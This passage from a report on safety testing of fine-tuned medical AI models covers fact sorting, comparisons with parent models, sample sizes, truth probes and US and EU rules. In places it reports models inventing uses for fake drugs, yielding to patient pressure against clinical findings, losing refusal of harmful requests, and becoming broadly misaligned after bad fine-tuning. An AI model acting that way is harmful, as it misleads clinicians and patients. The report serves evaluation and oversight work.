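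Med-Gemini is the most relevant case for the question of internal encoding, and its error has several possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's distinction between real and invented anatomy, or taught it a misspelling while leaving that distinction intact. Gemini may also have confused the two names before any medical training. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the direct test proposed earlier on both Gemini and Med-Gemini, using the names of real and invented body parts instead of drugs.

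## Safety checks that domain fine-tuning should trigger

The developers of Med-Gemini, Galactica and Whisper had mostly tested for faults other than the ones outsiders found. The developer of a medical model can test directly for the damage that fine-tuning might cause, but has to collect the material for some of these tests before training starts.

### Before training: sort the facts

A developer should first find out which facts in the training data the parent model already knows. For question-and-answer data, this means asking the parent each question several times and comparing its answers with the one in the training set. Ten answers per question, far fewer than Gekhman and colleagues collected, are probably enough for a rough sort:

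- Known: most of the parent's answers match the training answer.
- Unknown: few or none match, and the wrong answers differ from one another.
- Contradicted: few or none match, and the parent keeps giving the same different answer.

Suppose the training set gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 3 grams. A parent model that answers "4 grams" nine times out of ten contradicts the data, while one that varies between 1, 2, 5 and 10 grams when asked repeatedly is guessing. Sorting models this way will produce some mistakes, since a model can also make the same guess every time.

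Before training, a clinician should review the facts on which the training data contradict the parent model. The developer can delete examples that are wrong or out of date. If the parent model is out of date instead, the example can stay, but the developer should run extra tests after training.

Several controlled experiments found that training on unknown facts did harm, so the evidence for counting them is strong. There is less evidence on contradicted facts, and it concerns false claims rather than true updates.

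A developer with millions of journal articles can draw a random sample of claims, turn them into questions, and sort the questions by how well the model knows the answers. If 20% of 400 sampled claims are unknown to the model, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The developer should also remove retracted articles from the corpus, because a retraction notice alone may not be enough.

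The developer should also set aside some known facts for testing, and write down in advance how each test will be scored and what counts as a failure. Which of Rasmussen and Qin's two models was better calibrated depended on the scoring rule, so a developer who chooses the rule after testing can choose one that gives the result they want.

### After training: compare the specialist with its parent

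| Check | Damage it detects | Evidence that fine-tuning can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on facts the parent knew | Facts that the specialist has lost or can't retrieve | Strong, but mostly from trivia questions |
| ECE and AUROC | Confidence that no longer tracks accuracy | Mixed: UltraMedical was more overconfident than a general counterpart, MedGemma less |
| Abstention on unanswerable and answerable questions | Lost readiness to say "I don't know" | Moderate: experiments on general questions, and one medical pair with very few abstentions |
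| Questions about invented drugs and equally rare real ones | Treating inventions as real | Weak: few direct comparisons |
| Cases in which the patient contradicts the clinical findings | Dropping a right judgment under pressure | Weak: one comparison on 40 cases, not clearly beyond chance |
| Harmful requests over several turns | Lost refusal | Strong for the II-Medical models, but some other medical models improved |

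The abstention, invented-drug and refusal checks also need questions on which the desired behaviour is the opposite: answerable questions, real drugs and harmless requests.

The developer should run the checks on medical questions and on questions from other fields. Ye and colleagues found that damage also tends to occur outside the training topics, though it is smaller there.

Developers should compare the fine-tuned model with the exact model that training started from. If that was a base model, they should also compare against the finished assistant that users would otherwise have, because the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, as it did for Aloe's safety.

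At first, most developers can skip the control model trained on non-medical text. A specialist model that abstains too rarely is unfit for release whatever the cause, so the control is worth training only when the developer needs to know what to fix.

Some failures have simple remedies. If ECE has risen but AUROC hasn't fallen, temperature scaling may be enough. If abstention has fallen, the developer can add "I don't know" answers to questions unfamiliar to the parent model, as Kang and colleagues did.

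### How many questions the comparison needs

Suppose the parent abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions, and the developer wants to notice if the specialist abstains on only 50%. If each model answers its own random sample, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two abstention rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 questions per model. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530.

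Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number. Let b be the share of questions on which only the parent abstains, and c the share on which only the specialist does. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

If b is 0.15 and c is 0.05, abstention still falls by ten points, but about 150 questions are enough. The reduction depends on how closely the models' decisions to abstain match. If those decisions were unrelated, b would be 0.30 and c would be 0.20, and the formula would give 385 questions again.

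The specialist may be damaged even if a test finds no significant difference. If two models each abstain on 60% of 385 separate questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

ECE needs large samples too. In a bin of 40 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance. The developer should therefore use the same number of questions for both models and avoid very small bins.

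Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Suppose the specialist model never invents a dose in 300 questions about drugs that don't exist. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 such questions a year would make about 100 errors. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

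The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 20 cases and makes 15 versions of each by changing the patient's age or the wording. If all the versions of a case pass or fail together, the developer has only 20 independent trials, and zero failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The test of ChatGPT Health came close to this pattern, since most of the missed emergencies were versions of a single asthma case.

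### When to add a truth probe

A probe is most useful after a fine-tuned model has failed a behavioural check, for example by describing the uses of invented drugs more often than the model it was tuned from. If a newly fitted probe can still separate invented drugs from real ones, retraining how the model answers may be enough. If it can't, the developer has more reason to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data.

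Probes also help when the fine-tuning data contradict what the parent model learned, because the fine-tuned model may output a new guideline while still encoding the old one internally. Once calibrated, the same probe can flag doubtful answers after the model is deployed.

A probe can't replace the behavioural checks. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a model can behave badly even when its truth signal is clear, and even the harder probe used by Slocum and colleagues missed the most plausible implanted falsehoods. A hospital that rents a model through a vendor's interface usually can't see the model's activations, which a probe needs.

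### Outside data and monitoring

A specialist model that passes these comparisons still needs a test on data from sites not used in its training. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly advises in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. The Epic sepsis model is a good argument for such testing and for having outsiders define the right answers, since much of its apparent accuracy came from Epic's own definition of sepsis.

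The developer can then run the model on live cases without showing its output to clinicians, which is called shadow deployment. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, shadow deployment is one of five forms of clinical testing in a discussion paper that FDA released in August 2026. The other four are tests on past patient data, conversations with actors playing patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and prospective studies.

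Once the model is in use, the paper suggests repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for drift. A hospital can also easily track the abstention rate, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. A sudden fall would be worth investigating, though it might only mean that users had started asking easier questions.

Hospitals should repeat the benchmarks whenever a vendor updates the underlying model, which may happen without notice. Innolitics proposes rerunning them automatically every night and advises device makers to negotiate for fixed model versions and advance warning of changes.

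Clinicians who read every output will catch some of the remaining errors. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) reports that in studies of AI that detects lung nodules on X-rays, false-positive rates ranged from 5.8% to 27.6% before radiologists reviewed the results and from 2.4% to 12.6% afterward. Review seems to have roughly halved the false positives, so it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

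### Matching the checks to the change

The table lists the checks needed for each change to a medical AI system, based on what the change could plausibly damage. Some changes don't need the full set. "Retrieval" means the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

| Change | What it can damage | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt or retrieval only | Answers, calibration and abstention, but not what the weights store | Medical versions of the behavioural checks, with some false passages among the retrieved documents |
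| Light tuning on facts the parent knows | Calibration, abstention and refusal | All six comparisons, with a smaller sample outside medicine |
| Training on new facts | All of these, and old facts, especially about similar names | All six at full size, accuracy on known facts during training, and real drugs with similar names |
| Training on facts that contradict the parent | All of these, and possibly honesty on unrelated subjects | The checks for new facts, open questions on unrelated subjects, free-text questions about the update, and a probe |

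Changing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase anything stored in them. It can still change the model's answers a great deal, as it did when Dies and colleagues added synthetic statements to their prompts.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found that training on familiar facts can inflate a model's confidence, so calibration needs a full-size test even for this kind of tuning, which looks the safest.

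Continued pretraining on a journal archive belongs in the last row, because some of the archive's claims will contradict the parent model and the developer can't find them all. Using LoRA doesn't justify moving a project to a higher row, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found misalignment even with LoRA.

The checks should also depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, would rate a device by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. In its examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising on a change of insulin dose ranks high, although the device only gives information in both cases. A model that advises on insulin may need the full set of checks even when only its prompt has changed.

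### What US rules require

US requirements depend first on whether the software is legally a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. FDA's existing policies still apply to software that meets the definition of a device, including software for patients.

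Under the January 2026 revision, FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But many existing policies remain, and the revision is not a fundamental deregulation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. If a fine-tuned model qualifies for the exemption, FDA doesn't require its developer to run new tests after retraining it.

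For a device, the manufacturer must generally make a new submission to FDA when a change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan offers a way round repeated submissions. The manufacturer sends the plan with its original application, and once FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. The plan has three parts:

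1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this structure. A manufacturer could, for example, plan to fine-tune its model on new guidelines every quarter and release an update only if ECE stays below 0.05 and abstention falls by no more than five points. Releasing an update that missed either limit would depart from the authorised plan.

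The plans are optional and FDA's guidance is not binding. Alshahrani and Behzad overstate its legal force when they describe FDA's approach as making managing hallucination a "lifecycle obligation".

The discussion paper comes closer to the checks in the plan above, but FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. According to Innolitics' summary, the paper lists ten things to benchmark, including calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. False confidence about outdated information would count as a safety failure. Models would also have to recognise emergencies, give consistent answers when a question is reworded, and stay within their intended use without refusing too much.

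A modified device would repeat the same benchmarks, with its own results before release as the baseline rather than those of the general model it was built on. If the first round of fine-tuning had already made the model less willing to abstain, later versions would be compared with that damaged model.

A device can also be hard to compare with its parent model when another company made that model. MedTech Dive reports that device developers and FDA may not know how such a model works. To address this, the paper proposes a voluntary file in which the model's maker would confidentially give FDA details such as where the training data came from and the model's known failures in healthcare.

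### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for medical devices. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties cover only the modification, and the developer has to document the changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

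Few medical models will reach the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a developer continues pretraining all its weights on 20 billion tokens of medical text. Each token takes about the same compute in both runs, so the extra training uses about 0.13% of the original total. The developer would need to train on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

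WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold is meant to indicate a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold is a poor guide to the damage considered here, because fine-tuning on a few thousand wrong answers about health was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

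Medical devices that contain AI remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations, as the industry body MedTech Europe (2026) complains. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to them yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection.

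Once the duties apply, Article 43 of the AI Act will require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the American change plan.

No rule in either jurisdiction specifically requires a developer to sort training facts by whether the parent model can already reproduce them, compare the specialist model with its general parent, ask the specialist about invented drugs, or run a truth probe. A regulator might still ask for some of these tests when it reviews a particular device, and a manufacturer can include them in its change plan.

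### The case against heavy testing

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, among others, so it has an interest in lighter rules. Its point about delay is still sound when the new model is better than the old one. MedGemma-4B correctly answered about 14 more of every 100 complete exam questions than its parent did, and users have the less accurate model while the new one is being tested.

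The cost depends mostly on who grades the answers. Running six checks both inside and outside medicine gives 12 comparisons. With 385 questions per comparison and two models, that makes 9,240 answers. A computer can score multiple-choice answers almost for free. If all the answers were free text and clinicians spent two minutes on each, grading would take them about 308 hours. A language model could do much of the grading, and Innolitics reports that FDA's paper allows for this if the grading model is independent and qualified. Clinicians would still have to check a sample of its grades.

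Frequent testing also produces false alarms. In each comparison, the test described above has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant decline in an undamaged model. Over 12 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. A single benchmark run every night at the same significance level would raise about nine false alarms a year. Repeating any failed check on fresh questions would cut the 26% chance to below 1%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real ten-point fall from 80% to 64%.

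The evidence of harm is mixed, and some medical models did better on calibration or safety than the models they were fine-tuned from. A reasonable compromise is therefore to start by running the automated comparisons on every fine-tuned model, and to use probes, control models and prospective studies only for those that fail or that give high-risk advice.

Some developers would rather shift effort from pre-release testing to monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. FDA's discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics supports the exchange, arguing that a pre-release study covers only one version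 of a model at one moment and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything.

Monitoring catches failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have reached users. Suppose a model invents a dangerous dose in 0.1% of its answers, and clinicians review 100 answers a week. They would need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. By then, a service giving 10,000 answers a week would have made about 300 such errors. Tests for errors that could kill someone should therefore be run before release, while it is reasonable to leave slow drift in calibration to monitoring.
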